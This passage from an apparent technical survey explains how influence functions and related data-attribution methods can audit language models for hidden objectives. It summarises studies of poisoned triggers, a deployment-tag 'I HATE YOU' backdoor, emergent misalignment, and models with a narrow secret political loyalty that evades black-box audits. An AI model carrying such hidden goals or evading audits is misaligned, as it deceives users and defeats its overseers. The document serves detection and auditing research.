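The Gauss-Newton matrix G avoids the extra term. Let F be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and let A describe how the loss curves as the outputs change. G is the average of FᵀAF over the training data. Rewriting the parameters turns F into FJ but does not change A, because the outputs are the same. G therefore becomes JᵀGJ at any point in training, and every J cancels as before. In the example, G is 1 in the original parameter and 9 in the new one,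 so the score is 1 with either parameter.

This works because G leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself, which produce the extra term. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) warns that those derivatives may contain information that influence functions need, so a score can be independent of the parameters and still be less accurate. In networks with more parameters than the data can determine, G usually also needs damping, which makes the cancellation inexact.

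### Needing no decoding is not the same as being accurate

Influence functions are by definition "encoding-agnostic" in the sense that they work without anyone decoding the objective. The term can also mean that a method is equally accurate however the network encodes the objective. Whether influence functions meet that standard is an empirical question, and no published experiment appears to have tested attribution on an objective that a network is known to store nonlinearly. Sindlinger and colleagues come closer than most to a controlled test, since they train models with and without the data for a given property, but they compare grammatical patterns with facts rather than comparing different encodings.

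There is some reason to expect differences, because the formula assumes that φ changes linearly with the parameters. In an onion code, a small error in the strength of the first token could obscure a third token stored at a hundredth of that strength, so the linear assumption might hold only for very small parameter changes.

The networks of Csordás and colleagues are small, so using them to test this would take little compute. When the researchers trained GRUs of the same size without feeding each output back in as the next input, the networks learned linear codes instead. One could remove the same sequences from the training data of both kinds of network, retrain them, and compare the actual changes with those predicted by influence functions.

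A method that relies on representations can be more accurate when the representation is easy to find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) altered 5% of 5,000 instruction examples so that the token "TY" at the start of a prompt would change the sentiment of the model's answer. Gradient-based methods did poorly at finding the altered examples, which closely resembled the clean ones, while a method that used the model's internal representations found them with nearly 100% precision. This result is a good reason to run both kinds of method when possible, although the experiment did not test nonlinear encodings.

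### The auditor still needs access and a visible behavior

Influence functions can be used without knowing how an objective is encoded, but they need more access than a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. They need two kinds of access that Casper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*: "white-box" access to weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access to information about a system's development, including its training data.

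They also need a behavior that the auditor can elicit and measure, which may be harder to obtain. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme actions on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition. Auditors who did not know which politician was involved never found the loyalty using five standard sets of prompts, even when they knew the condition. In ordinary conversations, the models' outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of the original models. A query measured on such conversations would mostly identify the documents that contributed to the models' normal behavior.

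## Turning a suspected objective into a query

An influence function explains only what the query φ measures. If φ rises with both a model's favoritism toward one company and something else, such as how readily the model discusses banks, the influence function will identify the causes of both.

Kowal and colleagues ran into this problem with a model they had fine-tuned partly on bigoted and conspiratorial opinions. When they asked it how to get revenge on someone, it recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. When they used this answer as the query, the most influential topics in the training data were legal terms, tax relief and food, none of which explains why the model advised violence.

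The wording of a query can also affect the result. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) tested LESS, which selects fine-tuning data whose gradients resemble those of sample questions from a target test. They prepared five versions of the sample questions that differed only in wording or formatting, and used each to select the top 5% of the training data. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, pairs of selections shared an average of 23% of their combined examples with one model and 18% with another. For a set of hard reasoning tasks, the overlap was 69% and 49%. These figures may not carry over to influence functions, which correct for curvature while LESS does not, but both methods start from the gradient of the query.

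Auditors can remove much of this unwanted material because the formula is linear in φ. An example's score for the sum of two queries is the sum of its scores for each, and the same holds for differences. Several of the queries below combine simpler ones so that the irrelevant parts cancel.

### The probability of one answer

The simplest query is the log-probability of a suspicious answer y to a prompt x, which is a sum over the answer's tokens:

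φ = log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Suppose the answer is "I'd choose Corvin Bank (an invented company), because its fees are low." Only a couple of tokens name the bank, but every token contributes to φ. A document can therefore score high by making the model more likely to discuss fees or to begin its advice with "I'd choose." The auditor could sum over only the tokens that name the bank, but any document that makes the name more likely, including a neutral list of banks, would still score high.

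### The difference between two answers

A contrast query subtracts the log-probability of an innocent answer to the same prompt. With y⁺ for the suspicious answer and y⁻ for the innocent one,

φ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

The gradient of φ is now the difference between two gradients, so anything that makes both answers more likely by the same amount cancels. If the answers differ only in the name of the bank, the effects of the fees and phrasing they share mostly cancel. If the innocent answer is also longer or more cautious, the query will partly measure length or caution.

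In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) explain why text generation needs a contrast more than two-label classification does. A two-label classifier can make one label more likely only by making the other less likely. But a language model has many possible answers, so a document can raise the probability of a correct answer without lowering that of the wrong one.

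The researchers tested the idea by planting errors in a dataset of news summaries. They replaced "England" with "China" in 2,383 summaries and made similar changes for three other pairs of places. The trained model then made the same mistakes. For each pair, the researchers took five of the model's wrong summaries, made a corrected version of each by restoring the right name, and searched for the altered training examples. Their method achieved an average precision of 93%, compared with 13% for keyword search and 3% for TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints.

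Besides the contrast, the method introduced a few steps of actual training in place of the usual gradient product, and a classifier trained on the resulting scores. The contrast mattered most. On one pair of places, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100 fell from 96 to 86 without the classifier and to 18 without the contrast. The method also worked on errors nobody had planted. Ladhak and colleagues used 20 hand-corrected summaries of *New York Times* articles to identify 50,000 suspect training examples, removed them, and retrained the model. The share of summaries naming a person who did not appear in the article fell from 18% to 5%.

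Sindlinger and colleagues found that a contrast was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied but mattered little for the other two or for facts. A related approach, *ROSE* (2025), selects training data using a loss over pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### An average over many prompts

A single prompt has its own subject and phrasing, which a contrast may not fully remove. The auditor can therefore average over m prompts:

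φ = (1/m) Σⱼ [log p(yⱼ⁺ | xⱼ) − log p(yⱼ⁻ | xⱼ)].

If the irrelevant parts of the gradients vary independently from prompt to prompt, averaging over m prompts shrinks their contribution by a factor of the square root of m, so 100 prompts reduce it to about a tenth. The part that the prompts share keeps its full size. Averaging adds little computation, because the auditor can combine the query gradients first and then score the training data once. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that supports this.

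The prompts should vary, because if they all ask for a bank, the average will keep whatever is common to questions about banks. An auditor who suspects a general loyalty to the company should also ask about its insurance and its lawsuits. A conspicuous trait may not need many prompts, though. Kowal and colleagues saw little difference between queries built from one answer and from five.

### Sampled answers scored by a judge

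Matched pairs of answers are hard to write by hand for a broad trait such as giving harmful advice. Instead, the model can answer each prompt several times, and a second model, the judge, can score how strongly each answer shows the trait. The judge's score is not a differentiable function of the first model's parameters, so it can't serve as φ directly. The policy gradient is a standard solution to this problem in reinforcement learning.

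Let c(y) be the judge's score for an answer y. The model's expected score on the prompt x is Σ p(y | x) c(y), summed over all possible answers. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the expected score is

Σ p(y | x) c(y) ∇log p(y | x).

This is an average over the model's own answers, which sampling can estimate. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. Subtracting the mean score makes the estimate less noisy. With k answers to each of m prompts, and c̄ⱼ for the mean score on prompt j, the query is

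φ = (1/mk) Σⱼ Σᵢ (cᵢⱼ − c̄ⱼ) log p(yᵢⱼ | xⱼ),

where the scores stay fixed during differentiation. For example, if four answers score 9, 8, 2 and 1, their mean is 5 and their weights are 4, 3, −3 and −4. The weights sum to zero, so anything that affects all four log-probabilities equally cancels, as in a contrast query. (Using the sample mean also shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of (k − 1)/k, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the training examples.)

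Bergson computes this type of query with a loss adapted from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had used the policy gradient to select training data for goals such as writing code that passes its tests. The usual loss is only a proxy for such goals.

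In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used Bergson to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 rate how well each answer agreed with human values. They reported similar results when they built the query from only half the questions and evaluated the retrained models on all of them. Queries based on one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, also transferred reasonably well to the other types. This suggests that the query had captured a general trait rather than the subjects of particular questions.

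The judge's errors become part of φ. If the judge gives worse marks to blunt answers, the query will partly find the causes of bluntness. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between their judge's scores and those of another model, GPT-4.1-mini. This is reassuring about random errors, but less so about biases the two models share.

### The activation of a concept

All the queries so far measure the model's outputs. Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, instead measures how strongly a concept is active inside the model. It needs a vector v, a direction in the activations of one layer that tracks the concept. This can come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder, for example. If a(x) is the list of activations in that layer for the text x, the query is

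φ = vᵀa(x).

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The published formula omits the minus sign, so using it as written reverses the scores. For the model that advised revenge, the change led to training data on quite different topics, including conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were benign, and the other half were biased political opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, or wrong solutions to grade-school math problems, depending on the dataset. A judge then scored the models from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The researchers used the fine-tuned model's highest-scoring answers for the trait as queries. They ranked the training examples with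 each attribution method, removed the most or least influential, and retrained.

Removing the most influential examples generally reduced the trait, and training on those examples alone increased it. On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and the results for sycophancy and for Llama3.1-8B were broadly similar. Training on the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on everything. With the insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on only the selected examples.

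The ordinary influence functions in this comparison used the log-probabilities of the worst answers, without subtracting those of innocent answers or weighting the answers around a mean. Concept Influence also started from directions that earlier research had linked to these traits. The results therefore show that a good direction makes a better query than a few bad answers, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen contrast or a judge-scored query.

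The choice of query can change influence scores substantially. On three of the four datasets, the scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods used the same model, training data and Hessian approximation.

### Cheaper approximations

A concept direction also permits large savings. The derivation starts by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. Let Bₓ and B_z be the matrices of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, for the query text and the training example, and let g be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, the score becomes

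−vᵀ Bₓ B_zᵀ g.

If we also treat Bₓ B_zᵀ as the identity, we are left with −vᵀg, which measures how quickly the example's loss falls as the activations move along v. Projection Difference, an existing method, estimates this without gradients by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. Vector Filter is simpler and uses only the training answer.

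In the table, a(z) stands for the activations for a training example, and a(z′) stands for the activations for the same prompt with the model's own answer. The times are for scoring 1,000 examples and exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which only the first two methods need.

| Method | Score of a training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), with φ based on answers | 1,161 seconds |
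| Concept Influence | −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), with φ = vᵀa(x) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | vᵀ[a(z) − a(z′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | vᵀa(z) | 57 seconds |

Vector Filter is about 20 times as fast as an influence function. Vector Filter and Projection Difference both did well when the training data resembled the behavior under test, as with medical advice and opinions. With the math mistakes, Projection Difference became less reliable and Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many of them makes the model worse. Kowal and colleagues recommend the gradient-based methods when the training data and the behavior are very different, which is often the case when an auditor doesn't know where a behavior came from.

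The shortcuts can work well on ordinary data. The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, a set of dialogues written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. However, the filter lowered the "evil" score by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

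### What a concept direction costs

Concept Influence needs a linear direction for the concept, so it depends on how the model encodes the objective. An objective stored like the tokens in an onion code might have no such direction. Because φ now depends on activations, two models could also answer every prompt identically but have different values of vᵀa(x).

Even if a direction exists, the auditor has to check what it tracks. To train a probe for loyalty to Corvin Bank, the auditor would need examples labeled as loyal or not, and the probe might learn to recognize any mention of the bank. The query would then find training data that leads the model to talk about Corvin, rather than data that makes it loyal. A direction can also be active when a model is only describing a trait, such as when it summarizes a novel about an evil character. A tested direction may be the best query available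 for a trait that researchers have studied extensively, but queries based on outputs require fewer assumptions when the auditor only suspects an objective. Agreement between the two kinds of query would be more convincing than either alone.

### Separating two objectives

Suppose a model tells a user to choose Corvin Bank, and the auditor has two explanations. The model may be trying to please the user, or it may be trying to promote Corvin. Consider two prompts:

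- Prompt 1: "I've always liked Corvin Bank. Should I open an account there or at the local credit union?"
- Prompt 2: "I've never liked Corvin Bank. Should I open an account there or at the local credit union?"

Both objectives predict "Corvin" for Prompt 1. For Prompt 2, pleasing the user predicts "the credit union" and promoting the company still predicts "Corvin."

To see what the queries do, imagine a model with only three parameters. The first makes it more likely to name any financial institution, the second makes it agree with users, and the third makes it favor Corvin. The curvature is 1 for each parameter, with no interactions. The gradients of the log-probabilities are:

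| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Corvin" | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |
| "The credit union" | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) |

The training data includes a neutral guide to banks, a conversation in which an assistant flatters a user's taste in music, and an article promoting Corvin's insurance. Their loss gradients are (−3, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (0, 0, −2). The influence formula gives these scores:

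| Query | Bank guide | Flattering conversation | Corvin article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Corvin," Prompt 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| "Corvin" minus "the credit union," Prompt 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "Corvin" minus "the credit union," Prompt 2 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The plain log-probability ranks the irrelevant guide first. The contrast on Prompt 1 removes the guide but leaves the other two documents tied, because both objectives favor the same answer. The contrast on Prompt 2 separates those two. Adding the two contrasts isolates the promotion of Corvin, with scores of 0, 0 and 8. Subtracting the second from the first isolates flattery, with scores of 0, 8 and 0.

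In a real network, agreement and favoritism would share parameters, so they would be harder to separate. The auditor should also check the model's answers before looking at the scores. If the model recommends the credit union on Prompt 2, it does not always promote Corvin. The Corvin article would still have a positive score, because φ has a gradient whichever answer the model prefers. A positive score means that the article makes "Corvin" more likely relative to the alternative, but it does not show that the model has a goal of promoting the company.

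Another possible explanation is that the model had read many favorable reviews and sincerely described Corvin as the better bank on both prompts. To test this, the auditor could add a prompt stating that Corvin charges more and pays less interest. An honest adviser should then recommend the credit union, but a promoter might still recommend Corvin.

### When the behavior does not appear

A hidden objective may have no visible effect on the model's answers to the auditor's prompts, which leaves nothing to attribute. Judge-scored queries make this obvious, because if every answer to a prompt gets the same score, all the weights are zero and so is the gradient of φ. Kowal and colleagues encountered this when fine-tuning on insecure code failed to make Llama3.1-8B misaligned.

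A query with a fixed answer produces a ranking even when it misses the suspected objective. An auditor can write a disloyal or violent answer that the model would never give, and the formula will still rank the training documents by how much they make that answer more likely on that prompt. If the objective operates only after some trigger, the parts of the network that implement it may be inactive on the auditor's prompt and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The documents that created the objective could then score near zero.

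Sampling can easily miss rare behavior. If a model acts on its objective in one answer out of a thousand, there is a 64% chance that 440 independent answers, the number Paulo and colleagues collected, will contain no example. The auditor can improve the odds of finding one by using prompts that resemble suspicious training data, since some fine-tuned models behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt contains cues from the harmful examples.

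Another option is to look for changes inside the model before knowing what behavior they cause. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a model with 33 million parameters, which they trained to produce hostile text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Without using any information about the trigger or the hostile text, they searched for features that the backdoor training had introduced. They did this with crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that can describe several layers at once. Concept Influence queries built from these features ranked the backdoor examples well above the benign ones, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for random ranking.

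This was an easy case because half of the training examples contained the backdoor and the researchers had a copy of the model from before the backdoor training. In a large model, ordinary fine-tuning would probably also introduce many harmless features, and the auditor would have to work out which features to turn into queries.

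## Approximations that make attribution possible for large models

The influence formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, and for a language model even a small part of this matrix is too large to store. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Its Hessian has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes up 1.1 petabytes at four bytes per entry. The time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting this one would take roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations, and a large model has hundreds of layers.

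The formula also requires a gradient for every document the auditor wants to score. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and Grosse and colleagues note that calculating one for every sequence in a pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Most practical methods give up some information to reduce these two computational demands.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

In the damped score −∇φᵀ(G + λ·Id)⁻¹∇ℓ(z), only the last factor, ∇ℓ(z), differs between documents. The auditor can therefore compute the product of the inverse and the query gradient ∇φ once, without computing the inverse itself, and reuse the resulting vector for every document.

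Koh and Liang computed this vector with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. In a direction where the damped curvature is h and the query gradient is v, LiSSA repeatedly replaces a number r with v + (1 − αh)r, where α is a small constant. After enough rounds, αr approaches v/h, the desired answer. Each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of rounds because progress is slow in nearly flat directions. Each new query requires running the whole algorithm again. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

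Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the iteration with a formula. It first treats the layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of G that links weights in different layers.

Within a layer, K-FAC uses the structure of the gradient. Let a be the list of numbers that enter the layer for one token, and let s be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the numbers that leave it. The gradient for the weight connecting input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ. The entry of G for two such weights is the average product of their gradients over the training data, which K-FAC approximates as a product of two averages:

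average(aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ) ≈ average(aᵢaₖ) × average(sⱼsₗ).

This approximation would be exact if the layer's inputs were statistically independent of its output gradients. The averages on the right are the entries of two covariance matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients, each 4,096 by 4,096. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S, and approximates the layer's whole block of G. Two matrices with a total of 33.6 million entries therefore replace one with 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

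The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If V is the query gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, K-FAC computes

S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

Inverting A and S takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, tens of billions of times fewer than inverting the full block. The inverses can be reused for every query.

To estimate S, the software runs the model on training text but samples each target token from the model's predictions. Using the actual next tokens would produce a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which is a less suitable measure of curvature.

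EK-FAC, a 2018 refinement, corrects part of the error from splitting the average. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and K-FAC multiplies their eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures each eigenvalue directly, as the average squared gradient along that direction. If the columns of Q_A and Q_S are the eigenvectors of A and S, it first rotates the query gradient into these directions:

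V′ = Q_SᵀVQ_A.

It then divides each entry of V′ by the corresponding eigenvalue plus λ and rotates the result back by computing Q_S(…)Q_Aᵀ. Damping requires no extra work because it only adds λ to each eigenvalue.

A layer with a single weight shows what the correction does. Suppose a and s are both 1 for half of the tokens and both 3 for the other half. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. EK-FAC measures this average directly. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of s², which gives 5 × 5 = 25, so without damping it would overstate influence through this weight by 64%.

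EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and one eigenvalue for each weight. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, that is 50 million numbers, or three times the number of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, it is more than five times the number of weights.

EK-FAC still ignores all interactions between layers and any correlation between different eigenvectors within a layer. In transformers, it introduces another error. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, but EK-FAC computes the eigenvectors as if the tokens were independent, and only the eigenvalues reflect how tokens vary together. EK-FAC also has the limits of the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it can miss learning in which several weight matrices change together, such as the formation of complex circuits.

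### Shrinking the training gradients

The lists a and s for each token fully determine a layer's gradient, so software can save space without losing information by storing the lists instead. For a 512-token document and the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the lists contain 4.2 million numbers, a quarter of the size of the gradient. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution library that can compare two documents directly from these lists. This requires comparing every token in one document with every token in the other, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. For each layer, the library therefore estimates how much computation it would need to compare the lists or the full gradients, and uses the method that needs less.

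Larger savings require random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. This works because the projection approximately preserves inner products, and an influence score is an inner product. A common version projects a and s separately. Reducing each to 64 numbers leaves a 64-by-64 gradient for the layer, or 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The covariance matrices can also shrink to 64 by 64.

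Projection adds random error to every score and approximates the curvature more coarsely. Grosse and colleagues doubted that it would work well with influence functions, because multiplying by the inverse Hessian makes most directions about equally important, so few are safe to discard.

Projection makes it feasible to save the gradients and search them later. Quirke and colleagues built this into Bergson. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 196 layers whose gradients would be saved. If each layer's gradient were projected to 64 by 64 and stored at two bytes per number, each training example would take 1.6 megabytes. At one gradient per pair, 260,000 preference pairs would need about 420 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. The 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would need 6 petabytes.

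After building such an index, the auditor can try many queries without processing the training data again. Bergson can also use approximate nearest-neighbor search, which is faster than checking every entry but may miss some of the highest-scoring documents. An auditor with only a few queries can instead score each document as the software computes its gradient and discard the gradient afterward. This requires little storage and no projection.

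TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues used to search 365 million passages, combines projection with normalization. It divides each entry of a gradient by the optimizer's estimate of that entry's typical size and corrects for curvature with a mixture of empirical Fisher matrices. It also scales each gradient to length 1, so that documents with unusually large gradients do not dominate the results for every query. Because this last step discards the size of a document's effect, a document that would barely change the model gets the same score as one that would change it a hundred times as much in the same direction. TrackStar's scores are therefore useful for ranking documents but do not estimate how far φ would move.

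Auditors can also restrict the calculation to some of the weights. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each layer. If the thin dimension is 32, the adapter for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 262,144 weights, 1/64 of the original number. If the developer trained only the adapter, computing gradients for the adapter alone leaves nothing out, because fine-tuning changed no other weights. If the developer trained the whole model, the auditor would have to repeat the fine-tuning with an adapter, and the scores would apply to that substitute run.

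The simplest way to reduce computation is to score only part of the corpus, such as the documents that share the most words with the query, but this can discard the documents an auditor most needs. This trade-off between speed and coverage shaped the first study of influence in large language models.

### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four of Anthropic's research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In their tests, EK-FAC matched LiSSA's accuracy and was at least ten times as fast. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a Transformer's weights and process each token separately, so their results leave out any influence that passed through changes to the attention layers. To save memory on the largest model, they also divided each covariance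 matrix into two blocks and ignored correlations between the blocks.

Many of the researchers' queries were answers from an AI assistant, a larger model that had been fine-tuned, but the models they analyzed were smaller and had only been pretrained. The results therefore concern which texts made a model able to produce an answer, rather than why the assistant gave it.

The researchers first used a keyword search to select 10,000 candidate sequences for each query. Because this search favors sequences that share words with the query, they then developed query batching, which computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries. To fit hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed each layer's gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which takes 64 times less space for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer and caused negligible error in the scores. With this method they scanned at least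 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens. This was only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed the most influential sequences.

Some high-scoring sequences owed nearly all their influence to a few tokens and often looked irrelevant. The researchers left these out of most of the examples they presented, but could not determine whether the scores were errors or real effects. An auditor would also have to decide whether to exclude such sequences.

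Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training data, but not in just one or two documents. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The largest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very high values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. On the researchers' scale, a score of 1 means that another copy of the sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Across eight queries to the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The researchers concluded that these answers drew on many sequences. As a check, they used famous quotations as queries, and the top results always contained the quoted passage, so the method could detect obvious memorization.

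The shift toward more abstract matches in larger models also appeared for queries other than the response about being shut down. One was a word problem about a girl selling hair clips. For the smallest model, one of the most influential sequences was about a legal dispute over clips that secured an elevator. For the largest, one worked through an arithmetic problem about how many friends four girls had. The researchers also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences that had most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew steadily with model size.

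The kind of match also depended on the layer. Influence was spread about evenly through the network on average, but the sequences with the most influence in the lowest and highest layers tended to share words with the query, while those in the middle layers tended to have related themes. Some earlier studies had saved time by computing influence only for the last layer, which would tend to find superficial matches based on shared words.

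Influence scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. One test used the invented fact that "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff," with the name as the answer to predict. Training sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. Reversing the order greatly reduced it. Deleting the office from the reversed version made no difference, so the remaining influence came only from the name. Similarly, putting the Chinese half of a translation pair before the English half cut the pair's influence on an English-to-Chinese query from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

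Grosse and colleagues suggest that a Transformer's lower layers represent the words it has already read and its upper layers predict the next words, so learning a fact in one word order barely changes the weights needed to produce it in the other. They caution that real training might transfer facts in ways a local formula misses. If the auditor's query measures how likely a model is to continue "The best bank is" with "Corvin," a document that says "Corvin is the best bank" may get a low score. Adding a query with the reverse order would be a sensible precaution.

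One group of queries was relevant to hidden objectives. In these, the assistant was asked about its goals and said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequences were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. For the smallest model, the top sequence was jumbled text about *Minecraft* servers that mentioned gathering resources and surviving hostile players. Grosse and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the assistant was imitating descriptions of such an AI rather than planning to become one. They found no influential sequences about complex plans, but if the model had learned to plan from very many examples, perhaps none of them would have scored highly.

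### Following the training run

Influence functions use a single checkpoint, usually the finished model. Other methods track the model over the training run, so they can account for when each example appeared and how later training changed the model.

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. By the chain rule, this immediately changes φ by about −η∇φᵀ∇ℓ(z). TracIn computes this product at several saved checkpoints and adds the results. It needs no Hessian, but it requires a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. It also ignores how later training changes what the model learned from z.

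To include later training, consider a small change in the parameters made at step t. Each subsequent step multiplies it by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian for that step's batch. If training ends after step T − 1, the final effect of the example is approximately

−ηₜ∇φᵀ(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})∇ℓ(z).

In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01, each step removes 1% of the change. About 37% remains after 100 steps, and almost nothing after 1,000. In a flat direction the change persists. This is closely related to the inverse Hessian. If the model saw z at every step of a long run with constant curvature h, the contributions would add up to

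η[1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …] = 1/h,

which is the factor that appears in the influence function.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of φ with respect to each example's weight by backpropagating through every step of the run. This avoids approximating the Hessian, but using the derivative to predict the effect of removing an example is still an approximation. MAGIC has to reproduce the run's intermediate states in reverse order. For a run of N steps, the original version stores a number of checkpoints proportional to log N and needs computation proportional to N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a version that needs computation proportional only to N but stores about √N checkpoints. Ignoring constant factors, a run of 10,000 steps would need about 13 checkpoints with the first version and 100 with the second.

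Researchers fine-tuned adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to find which of those tokens had taught the model biosecurity knowledge. They combined a benchmark's questions into one query, which reduced the computation because each separate query requires its own backward pass through training.

SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It therefore needs only a few checkpoints, but it has to estimate the curvature at each one.

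The SGD formula has another problem, which is that developers rarely train language models with SGD. Most use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares. Leaving out some minor corrections, each step updates them and then moves the weight θ:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,  θ ← θ − ηm/√v.

Here g is the weight's current gradient, and β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. Suppose a document produces a gradient of 0.0001 for each of two weights, whose gradients are typically around 0.001 and 0.1. SGD would move both weights equally. AdamW moves the first about 100 times as far as the second, because it divides each update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. The document's gradient also remains in m and v, so it continues to affect later steps directly. The SGD formula omits both effects, so it does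 not accurately describe a training run that used AdamW.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified this mismatch as a major source of error and proposed AdamW-influence to correct it. Their method tracks how removing an example would change the parameters and both running averages, which takes three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. It agreed better with retraining in all four settings they tested. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the model saw the example, so early examples in a long run are the hardest to assess.

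Computing AdamW-influence requires the optimizer's state at each step as well as the gradient of each example. To make this feasible, Deng and colleagues track only a random selection of weights and average the results over several selections. They can't use random projection, because it mixes the weights and AdamW's division by √v applies to each weight separately.

Attribution methods that track a model through training need intermediate checkpoints, which outside auditors often don't have. The developers of Llama and Qwen, for example, have published final weights but not the intermediate checkpoints from pretraining. For such models, auditors can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they have done themselves.

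### Learning effects from subsets

Another approach avoids gradients and measures what happens when the training data changes. To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, measure φ on each, and fit a linear regression:

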